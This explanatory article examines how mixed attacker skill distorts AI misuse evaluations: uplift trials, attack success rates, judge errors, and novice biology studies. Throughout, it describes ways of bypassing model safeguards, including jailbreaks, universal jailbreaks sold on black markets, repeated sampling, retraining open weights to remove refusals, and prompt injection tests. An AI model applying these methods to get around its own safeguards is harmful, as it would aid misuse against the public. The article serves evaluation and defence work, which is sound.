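# How skill differences among attackers distort threat models for AI misuse

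## Attackers, skill and the tests meant to represent them

AI models that can explain laboratory work or write software can also help people who want to do harm. Companies and government institutes therefore test models for misuse, usually before release, by asking people to play the attacker, and the results depend heavily on who those people are. Suppose a company recruits a hundred untrained volunteers and gives each of them an hour to get a new model to help with a dangerous task that it ought to refuse. Three succeed. The company then gives the same model to a specialist who has spent years finding ways around such refusals, and she succeeds in an afternoon. Pooling the results gives four successes among 101 people, or about 4%, which is close to the volunteers' 3% and doesn't show that the specialist succeeded.

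Those numbers are invented, but real tests differ in the same way. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises run by companies and a hacker conference. Crowds of recruits had limited time and ordinary access to the model. Hand-picked experts had looser limits on time and computing power, and sometimes got versions of the model without its protections. The crowds tended to stay with harms that were easy to produce because they were short of time, so harder areas could go untested. Skill therefore explains only part of the gap between a crowd's results and an expert's, because the organisers also gave the two groups different time, access and targets.

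### Misuse, safeguards and jailbreaks

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines for developers, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, counting both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The guidelines stress that this risk depends on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, and on society's defences, as well as on the model itself.

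A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm, by what route and with what means. The person or group in that account is the threat actor, or attacker. What is worth testing depends on the attacker. *Managing Misuse Risk* gives the example of software that finds security flaws automatically, which a criminal organisation and a state would use differently, so each needs its own threat model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) considers an insider who attacks their own organisation. Scouting the target from outside is a standard hacking skill, but this attacker already knows the target and would probably work from within its network. Testing how well a model helps with scouting would therefore reveal little about the risk from the insider, though it might be exactly the right test for an outsider.

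Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with misuse, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, checking users' identities and banning accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates system safeguards, which block harmful behaviour by a model the attacker can already use, from access safeguards, which keep the attacker off the system. Maintenance safeguards keep both effective as new attacks appear. The institute also advises developers to specify which threat actors their safeguards are meant to stop.

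A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Most work on some requests and fail on others. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as one that turns any question into one the model answers as though it had no safeguards, and that is automatic or trivially easy to apply.

A red team is a group of people whom a developer pays or otherwise rewards for finding such holes. The US military used the name as early as the 1960s for staff who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, so a red team originally represented one particular adversary. AI red teams often have no particular adversary in mind. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues examined, broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones.

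### Two kinds of skill, and what is not skill

Attackers need two different kinds of skill. Domain skill is competence in the harmful activity itself, such as laboratory biology or breaking into computer networks. Elicitation skill is the ability to get useful or forbidden help from an AI model.

An attacker can know a subject well and have almost no skill at getting past a model's safeguards, or the reverse. A virologist with twenty years of lab experience knows which step of a procedure usually fails and what to ask about it, but she may ask once, meet a refusal and give up. A practised jailbreaker may get a long, detailed answer to the same question within minutes, but if he knows no biology, he can't tell whether the answer is right or what to ask next. Testing only with virologists could therefore make the safeguards look stronger than they are, while testing only with jailbreakers could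 make them look useless even though none of the testers could have used the answers they got.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, separates two kinds of skill in a scheme for describing attackers. "Prior domain knowledge" is the expertise that an attacker has independently of AI. "Technical sophistication" is the ability to use, host, extend or modify a model, and it ranges from writing prompts in a chat window to altering a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The upper end matters because some developers publish their models' weights. An attacker who can retrain a downloaded model can train away its refusals instead of finding prompts that get around them.

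Elicitation skill has also been easier to pass from one person to another than domain skill. A universal jailbreak is elicitation skill in a form that others can copy. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend, which only makes sense if the virologist in the example could buy one too. Much domain skill is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the work rather than by reading about it, and Zhang cites research on weapons programmes that identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint. Whether that still holds is part of the dispute about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts published in February 2026, found that models can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, for instance by troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

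Money, time and organisation are also separate from skill. Zhang's scheme has four further attributes, which are the group's structure, its existing equipment and facilities, its budget, and how long it can keep going. A group can rank high on some of these and low on others. A small cell of extremists might have little money and no special facilities, yet know its subject well and be willing to work for months. Labels such as "low-skilled" or "sophisticated" cannot describe that cell, and rankings that run from amateurs to state teams, such as the operational capacity levels of the research organisation RAND, combine several of these attributes. Even a definition of "novice" can include a limit on money. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available, which excludes rich beginners and groups of beginners.

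### Uplift and attack success rate

Most tests of AI misuse measure either uplift or attack success rate. Uplift is how much AI improves what a person can do. Attack success rate is the share of attacks on a model's safeguards that a judge counts as successful.

Nobody can watch the same person attempt the same task for the first time twice, so researchers usually estimate uplift by comparing groups. They assign similar people at random, give one group access to a model, and leave the other with existing tools. In the definition quoted by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, those existing tools are things like internet search. In its simplest form:

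uplift = average performance with AI − average performance without AI

Uplift is the difference between an attacker's chances of success with and without AI, so it doesn't show how high those chances were to begin with. Suppose that AI raises a group of beginners from a 5% to a 20% chance of completing a task, and a group of specialists from 80% to 85%. The uplift is 15 percentage points for the beginners and 5 for the specialists, yet any one specialist remains far more likely to succeed. Uplift is therefore a good measure of what the model added, but not of how dangerous a person is.

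Organizations also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers use it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means changes between versions of a model rather than changes in people. The same guidelines ask researchers to say whether their participants are novices or experts in the domain, and whether they are used to working with AI. A result for people who know AI well but little biology should not be applied to people who know biology well but little about AI.

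Uplift studies also leave out other features of real attackers. Law and ethics prevent researchers from asking participants to build weapons, so they often substitute harmless tasks that require similar techniques. The participants are volunteers who work for a fixed period, whereas an attacker chooses when to stop. Some studies, including one described in the *International AI Safety Report*, supply a model without the relevant safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure what information the model can provide, but it gives every participant answers that might otherwise take skill to elicit. The study then cannot show how many of them would have got an answer from the model that the public uses.

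Attack success rate measures how often people get past a model's safeguards, but not whether doing so helps them do more than they could have done anyway. The model's reply may contain only information that is already in textbooks.

It is also less simple than it sounds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the figure usually counts goals rather than attempts: it is the fraction of harmful requests that the attacker eventually got answered. That makes it sensitive to persistence. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

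1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly fail if they try once, but has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. That number comes from a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 replies to choose from for each request and its rival had one. In another study, researchers put 160 requests once each to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, and reported success on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same requests to it fifty times each, counted a request as a success if any attempt worked, and got 83%. Their settings and judge differed somewhat, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition plausibly explains most of the difference. Repeating a request takes patience or a short program, and hardly any skill.

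Errors by the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Success rates are still useful, but they need to be reported with who was attacking, how often they could try and what counted as success.

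An attacker gains from a model only if they can get an answer out of it and the answer adds to what they could already do. Both conditions have to hold for the same attacker, so multiplying an uplift figure from a trial with biology students by a success rate from a contest among jailbreakers describes a person whom neither test observed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* makes the related point that the effort needed to evade safeguards indicates a level of risk only when combined with an estimate of how much that effort would deter real attackers.

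### Raising beginners or multiplying experts

Without AI, many would-be attackers are beginners and a few are specialists. AI could narrow this gap in ability, making many more people capable of serious harm. It could also widen the gap by helping specialists work faster, attack more targets, or do things that were previously beyond anyone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that surveyed 272 experts, includes both possibilities in its description of chemical and biological misuse, in which non-experts could create existing weapons and experts could create more novel agents. Both effects can occur together, and the balance may differ between biology and hacking. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, which effect dominates in biology and chemistry is still debated.

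Attackers' skill affects which protections are worthwhile. A safeguard can do a lot of good against beginners without being unbreakable, but bypassing it has to take more time and effort than most of them will put in. Refusals, filters, account bans and identity checks all add to that effort. Widely shared universal jailbreaks are especially damaging because they remove it for everyone at once. Barriers outside the model also help. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report* think that getting equipment and regulated materials, and then carrying out complex procedures, would still defeat many novices. Screening orders for synthetic DNA strengthens that barrier.

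Those measures are less effective against a specialist, who may already have a laboratory and a plausible reason for her orders. Her questions may be narrow and technical, much like a legitimate researcher's, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block honest researchers. If she belongs to a well-equipped team, it may run a downloaded model on its own machines, where no company can see the requests or close the account. Protection then has to come from tighter security around the most capable models, limiting access to certain tools to vetted organisations, and defences that work whoever the attacker is. The *International AI Safety Report* lists several such defences, including faster repair of software flaws, disease surveillance and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Vetting is weak against insiders, who would pass it.

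A developer that misjudges the balance between skilled and unskilled attackers could spend heavily on stopping people who were never likely to succeed, or guard against a few professionals while leaving many less skilled attackers unchecked. Judging that balance requires evidence of how much AI helps attackers at each skill level when they have to get past the safeguards themselves, and of whether the test participants were similar enough to those attackers for the results to apply to them.

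## How averages over mixed attackers mislead

Suppose that 100 people test a model's safeguards. Ninety-five are novices, who get past the safeguards on 0.5% of their attempts. Five are experts at jailbreaking, who succeed on 20% of theirs. Everyone makes the same number of attempts, and the organisers report a single success rate:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.475%

The numbers are invented, and real testers' success rates would change as they learned from failures or got bored. But nobody in this group has a success rate close to the 1.475% average, which is about three times the novices' rate and a fourteenth of the experts'. The experts made 5% of the attempts and had about two-thirds of the successes.

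### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. For *k* = 20 independent attempts, the formula for at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives:

| Attacker | Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Expert | 20% | 98.8% |
| Imaginary attacker with the pooled rate | 1.475% | 25.7% |
| Tester picked at random from the 100 | 0.5% or 20% | 14.0% |

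A developer who put the pooled rate into the formula would conclude that an attacker has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding. That is nearly three times a novice's chance and much too low for an expert, who is almost certain to succeed. It is also too high for the average attacker, whose chance is 0.95 × 9.5% + 0.05 × 98.8%, or 14.0%.

The average is wrong because an expert has more successes than she needs. She can expect four in 20 attempts, but only one counts towards "at least one". Pooling the rates before applying the formula treats her extra successes as if they were spread among the novices.

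The formula is concave in *p*, meaning that its curve flattens as *p* rises. Its second derivative is −*k*(*k* − 1)(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 2), which is negative whenever *k* is at least 2 and *p* is below 1. Over 20 attempts, raising *p* from 0.5% to 1.5% adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of success, while raising it from 20% to 21% adds about a quarter of a point. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about concave functions, implies that using the pooled rate overstates the average attacker's chance of success unless everyone has the same *p*. It still understates the chance for anyone whose own rate is above the average.

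The same error appears in real tests when some targets are harder than others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded on 2.68% of its attempts against another model, Claude Opus 5. If the scenarios had been equally hard, it should have succeeded at least once in nearly all 40, but it did so in only 27.

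Human testers produce a similar gap. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid remote workers tried to make versions of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini break instructions that should have taken priority. Against a version trained to resist this, they succeeded on 0.4% of attempts and made about 52 attempts per task. Allowing for rounding, the formula predicts success on 17% to 21% of tasks, but the workers succeeded on 11.7%. Differences in skill between workers would make the actual rate lower than predicted, but so would differences between tasks or in how long people kept trying.

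Unequal chances of success also change how quickly persistence leads to success. If every attempt has the same *p*, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead let *p* vary between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The chance that *N* attempts all fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, which is much slower. The exponent α depends on how many requests have a chance of success close to zero. The same mathematics would apply to a population of attackers with unequal skill. It also means that the ranking of attack methods after one attempt may change with more attempts. Against the model GPT-4.1-mini, one method started behind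 another and had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

Two groups with the same average can therefore pose different problems. A hundred testers who each succeed on 1.475% of attempts would produce the same pooled rate as the mixed group, but none of them would be nearly certain to succeed within 20 attempts. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly uneven distribution among attacks. Each of 384 machine-written attacks was repeated 50 times against the same target. Many almost never worked and others worked fairly often, but the average did not show this difference.

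### When the testers change

Suppose the developer now releases a second model that is twice as hard to attack. Novices succeed on 0.25% of attempts and experts on 10%. Recruitment has gone better this time, and 20 of the 100 testers are experts. The pooled rate is

0.80 × 0.25% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.2%

The second model is safer against both groups, but its overall score is about 50% worse. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to report each group's rate separately and apply the same weights to both models. With the original mix of 95 novices and 5 experts, the second model scores 0.74%, half the first model's rate. This comparison works only if the organisers recorded who was an expert and used the same definition of "expert" both times.

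The number of attempts each person makes can also change the weights. If each expert in the original group had made ten times as many attempts as each novice, the pooled rate would have been 7.2% instead of 1.475%, even though the people and their skills were the same. Experts may well keep trying for longer, especially if they enjoy the work or the organisers pay for successes.

Reweighting gives a clear answer in the invented case because the second model does better against all attackers. When one model does better against weak attackers and the other against strong ones, the ranking depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. In Anthropic's coding test, for example, the original automated attacker succeeded on 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 90.93% against Opus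 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1.

A safety filter diverted about 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the original test and about 64% in the test with the stronger attacker. All the successful attacks came through the older model, and the difference in diversion rates may explain much of the reversal. The test results compare the systems that Anthropic tested, including their filters, and are poor evidence about the two models on their own.

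### Missing the rare expert

Reweighting can't help if the test had no experts in it. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 would-be attackers is highly capable, and that a developer could somehow draw 100 testers at random from all would-be attackers. The chance of including at least one highly capable person is

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

More than nine times out of ten, the test would provide no direct evidence of what such a person could do. The developer would need about 2,995 testers to have a 95% chance of including one.

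If a sample of 100 testers includes one of these rare attackers, she makes up 1% of it, although people like her are only 0.1% of attackers. The pooled rate then gives her ten times the weight she should have. A random sample of 100 therefore almost always leaves these attackers out or counts them far too heavily. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but developers don't run the same test hundreds of times.

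If none of 100 random testers were highly capable, the developer still couldn't conclude that highly capable attackers are extremely rare. At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer could rule out only a share above about 3%, and 3% of 10,000 attackers would be 300 people.

Real developers have no list of attackers to draw from, so they recruit testers. For the test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people and asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, did it as a hobby or looked for security flaws full-time. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before. Recruiting experienced people makes sense when the aim is to find out what such people can do, and it is far cheaper than testing 2,995 people at random. But the proportion of experts, and therefore any average over the whole group, then depends on how the organisers recruited. To estimate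 what attackers more skilled than any tester could do, developers must also assume something about how skill and effort are distributed.

### Adding up the harm

To get from success rates to harm, a developer also needs to know how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do when they succeed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate risk from these four factors. Applied to each type of attacker in turn, they give

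expected harm = Σ *N*ᵢ × *A*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ × *H*ᵢ

where, for attackers of type *i*, *N* is their number, *A* is the attempts each makes in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* is the harm per success. Success here has to mean that the attack caused harm. Getting a forbidden answer from a model is only one step towards that.

In an online fraud example, again with invented numbers, 9,990 novices and 10 experts each make 20 attempts a year. Novices succeed 0.5% of the time and experts 20%. A novice's successful fraud costs the victim $1,000, and an expert's costs $100,000. The novices commit about 1,000 frauds costing $1 million in total, while the experts commit 40 costing $4 million. The experts therefore commit about 4% of the frauds but cause 80% of the losses.

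Averaging each factor over all 10,000 people and multiplying the averages underestimates the total loss, because the people who succeed most often also do the most damage when they succeed. The average success rate is 0.52% and the average loss per fraud, counting each attacker once, is about $1,100. The resulting estimate is $1.1 million, less than a quarter of the true $5 million. Averaging the loss over completed frauds instead of over people would give the right total, but this requires knowing who committed them.

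Experts don't always matter most. If every fraud cost $1,000, the novices would cause 96% of the losses. A companion paper to Murray and colleagues' work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the same four factors to nine kinds of cyberattack and found no consistent tendency for AI to help either low-level or high-level attackers more. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume which group matters more.

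The calculation is harder when attackers share what they know. Suppose one of the ten experts writes down a reusable method that raises a novice's success rate to 10%, and every novice gets it. The novices now commit about 20,000 frauds a year, and total losses rise from $5 million to $24 million, even if the expert commits no extra frauds herself. If only one novice in ten gets the method, total losses are $6.9 million. If all of them get it but the developer blocks it after a month, the extra losses are about $1.6 million rather than $19 million.

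So the novices' success rate depends partly on what the experts do. A test run before the method spread would give the wrong rate for novices afterwards, however many novices took part. The number of novices may also change, because an easy method attracts people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, partly because AI could affect the two differently.

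When attackers share methods, the chance that anyone finds one also matters. If each of the ten experts has a 10% chance of finding and releasing a method in a given year, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A low average success rate among testers is therefore little reassurance if one of them has found a method that everyone else could copy.

### What a success rate estimates

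The true success rates are known in the invented examples, but a real test yields only the number of successes and the number of attempts or requests, and someone has to decide what the resulting percentage measures. Chouldechova and colleagues approach this through measurement theory, which social scientists use for things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy. They compare a red-teaming result to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, and doctors use them to estimate what would happen to future patients.

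An attack success rate likewise estimates a probability in some wider population of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues specify that population with what they call a probabilistic threat model, which sets out what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each harmful goal, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information. Skill isn't a separate item, but it fits among the conditions. The 1.475% in the opening example estimates the success rate for a population in which experts make 5% of the attempts, so it would be a bad estimate for a criminal forum where experts make half of them.

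Comparing two success rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would make no sense, however many patients took part. The published comparison of two jailbreak methods did much the same thing. It allowed one method 392 replies per request and the other a single reply, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have let the lower-scoring method use 392 of the 500 attack variants it had already produced.

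To see how much repetition alone could do, they put 100 harmful requests to two small Llama 2 models, 49 times in each of 49 configurations. The success rate for a single reply was about 20% in most configurations, with exceptions where the replies were most random. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and 49 attempts were often enough for those to succeed at least once. The curve flattens here as it did in the opening example, because for a given average, repeated attempts succeed more often when the chances are spread more evenly across requests.

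Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing how attackers were allowed to search. Against Vicuna, a small open model, the first method led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 replies and the second could generate only one. When both were limited to five, the first trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

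Even within one event, the success rate depends on the choice of denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest with 8,648 successful attacks, which were 3% of the contestants' chats but 13% of the attacks they submitted.

### Who decides what counts as success

Chouldechova and colleagues' other requirement is measurement validity, meaning that the test measures the probability it is supposed to measure. Including "harmful" requests that aren't harmful can weaken validity. They examined a published set of 160 requests and considered whether answering the ten about political activities would break OpenAI's usage policy. Only one answer clearly would, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Another request in the set asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Anyone can get a model to answer questions like these, so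 including them makes unskilled attackers look more capable than they are.

Mistakes by the judge can have the same effect. If the judge recognises a fraction *t* of real successes and wrongly passes a fraction *f* of failures, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge in the opening example recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 2% of failures. The experts' measured success rate is then 19.6%, close to the true 20%. The novices' measured rate is 2.4%, almost five times the true 0.5%, and four-fifths of their apparent successes are the judge's mistakes. The measured pooled rate is 3.3%, more than double the true rate. A judge that seems accurate enough for testing experts may be nearly useless for testing novices, because novices fail so often that the judge's rare mistakes outnumber their real successes.

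Repeated attempts make this worse, because the same judge would wrongly find at least one success in a third of all runs of 20 failed attempts. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each, without any jailbreak. A simple check for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request. A language model with detailed scoring instructions counted successes for half of them, though some of those replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. When each request was made only once, neither judge found any successes, so repetition probably exposed some real weaknesses as well as producing false ones.

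In the same study, one attack method had a success rate of 96.0% across three models when scored by the refusal check, but 2.7% when scored by the more detailed judge. When the researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 only repeated the request, which passes a refusal check but doesn't help an attacker.

Researchers often don't state what they mean by success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, of which 66 reported attack success rates. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the program doing the judging.

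Wan and colleagues then applied eight judges from these papers to the same 1,040 replies, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model. One of the researchers labelled every reply by hand and counted successes in 4.2% of the Llama 2 replies and 5.0% of the Llama 3 replies. The automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judges agreed on nearly 90% of the replies, which were mostly obvious failures, but 39 of the 48 successes found by hand were among the 112 on which they disagreed. For one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, counting a 3 as success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

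Two of the judges even gave opposite results on which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judging program, classified 4.4% of Llama 2's replies and 1.9% of Llama 3's as successes, while OpenAI's moderation tool classified 3.5% and 7.7% as successes. The HarmBench difference could be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But HarmBench also missed many answers to requests for misinformation, and the moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

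The hand labels came from one person, so they aren't a perfect standard either. Wan and colleagues note that someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may not recognise a false claim about a country they know nothing about. The same presumably applies to specialised misuse, where an expert attacker may ask for one missing detail and a judge without her training may be unable to tell whether the reply supplied it.

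### When an average is the right number

An average is the right number for predicting a total. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, however unevenly skill is distributed. If a company expects a million attempts a month and experts make 5% of them, it should expect 14,750 successes. That could be enough to decide how many people to hire to review them, provided the average reflects the attempts the company will face rather than the mix of people who joined the test.

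Organisers can also use averages to compare two versions of a model if they randomly assign testers from the same pool to each version and give every tester the same number of attempts. The mix of skills in the two groups will then differ only by chance, so the difference between the averages estimates the overall improvement for that mix.

The pooled success rate won't show which attackers the improvement stops, though. One new filter might block every novice in the opening example but no experts, while another leaves the novices alone and cuts the experts' success rate from 20% to 10.5%. Both would lower the pooled rate from 1.475% to 1.0%. The first would be the better choice if the main worry were large numbers of small frauds. The second might seem better against a few dangerous specialists, but an expert with 20 attempts would still have an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

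When one success is enough to cause harm, as when someone discovers a jailbreak that others can copy, the developer needs to know how the most capable testers did and how many attempts they made. One confirmed success shows that the weakness exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism because it doesn't depend on a rate. Failure is harder to interpret, because even if all 100 testers fail, the attackers the developer is worried about may be more skilled than any of them.

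## Trials that give AI to novices

Researchers can recruit novices far more easily than people who could stand in for a state weapons team, so some of the largest experiments on AI misuse have used novices. Two experiments from February 2026, both testing models from mid-2025, produced results that seem to contradict each other. In one, people with AI completed a demanding series of laboratory biology tasks no more often than people without it. The other had people answer difficult biology questions at a computer, and those with AI were correct more than three times as often as those without.

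### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and about half came from biology-related fields, so not all of these lab beginners were new to biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

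The models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so the trial didn't test whether beginners could get past them. Participants worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a laboratory that already had the equipment. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Three of the five tasks made up a "core sequence" that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. These were separate exercises with safe materials, so someone who completed all three had not carried out the process from start to finish. The other two tasks were a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA.

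| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

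The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. If one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also says in its summary that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap that big. They calculated that, at the actual completion rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

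The trial was still informative about large effects. The 95% interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which is hard to reconcile with the 22-point gain that the researchers had planned for. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it, which would have meant about 21 finishers in the AI group rather than four. The 17 virologists in the survey were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Although this group was small, its error is a reason to be careful with threat models that rely on specialists' guesses about what beginners can do.

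AI helped most clearly with keeping cells alive. The 14-point difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059, in a test that looks only for a benefit), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference. Dropping people after random assignment can bias a comparison, though here the two groups lost almost equal numbers. A bigger concern is that the trial included several tasks, and the researchers didn't adjust for the chance that at least one would show a difference by luck.

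Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as for the main result by coincidence.) They estimated the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. This analysis probably gives the trial's best estimate of how much AI helps with a single task, because it draws on many more successes than the nine in the main result. But it was not part of the original plan, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others.

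The researchers also split four of the tasks into smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely involve the same people. A statistical model that allowed for this overlap put the probability of a benefit at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The one step where the AI group did no better was the last step of assembling DNA. AI models often gave people wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for that task. The AI group put in their first requests for materials sooner, but because of these errors they weren't noticeably quicker to request the right ones.

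### Questions on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve entirely at a computer. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer coding task, either with AI or without. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours. People using AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

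AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, and a ratio of odds is always further from 1 than the corresponding ratio of chances. The odds ratio for keeping cells alive in the laboratory trial was about 1.8.

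People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which they scored 53% and people without AI scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone doing that exercise received the key scientific paper at the start. A model can find the right literature for a beginner, so handing out the paper may have removed much of AI's advantage.

Experts had already attempted four of the sets using the internet but no AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. On questions about practical work with human pathogens, for example, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. On a set about molecular biology techniques, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. And because the experts didn't use AI, the comparison can't show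 whether AI has narrowed the gap between novices and experts who both use it.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, the model-only score was 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. That may be right, but this set had only 18 questions, and a few participants found some of them posted in full on the web.

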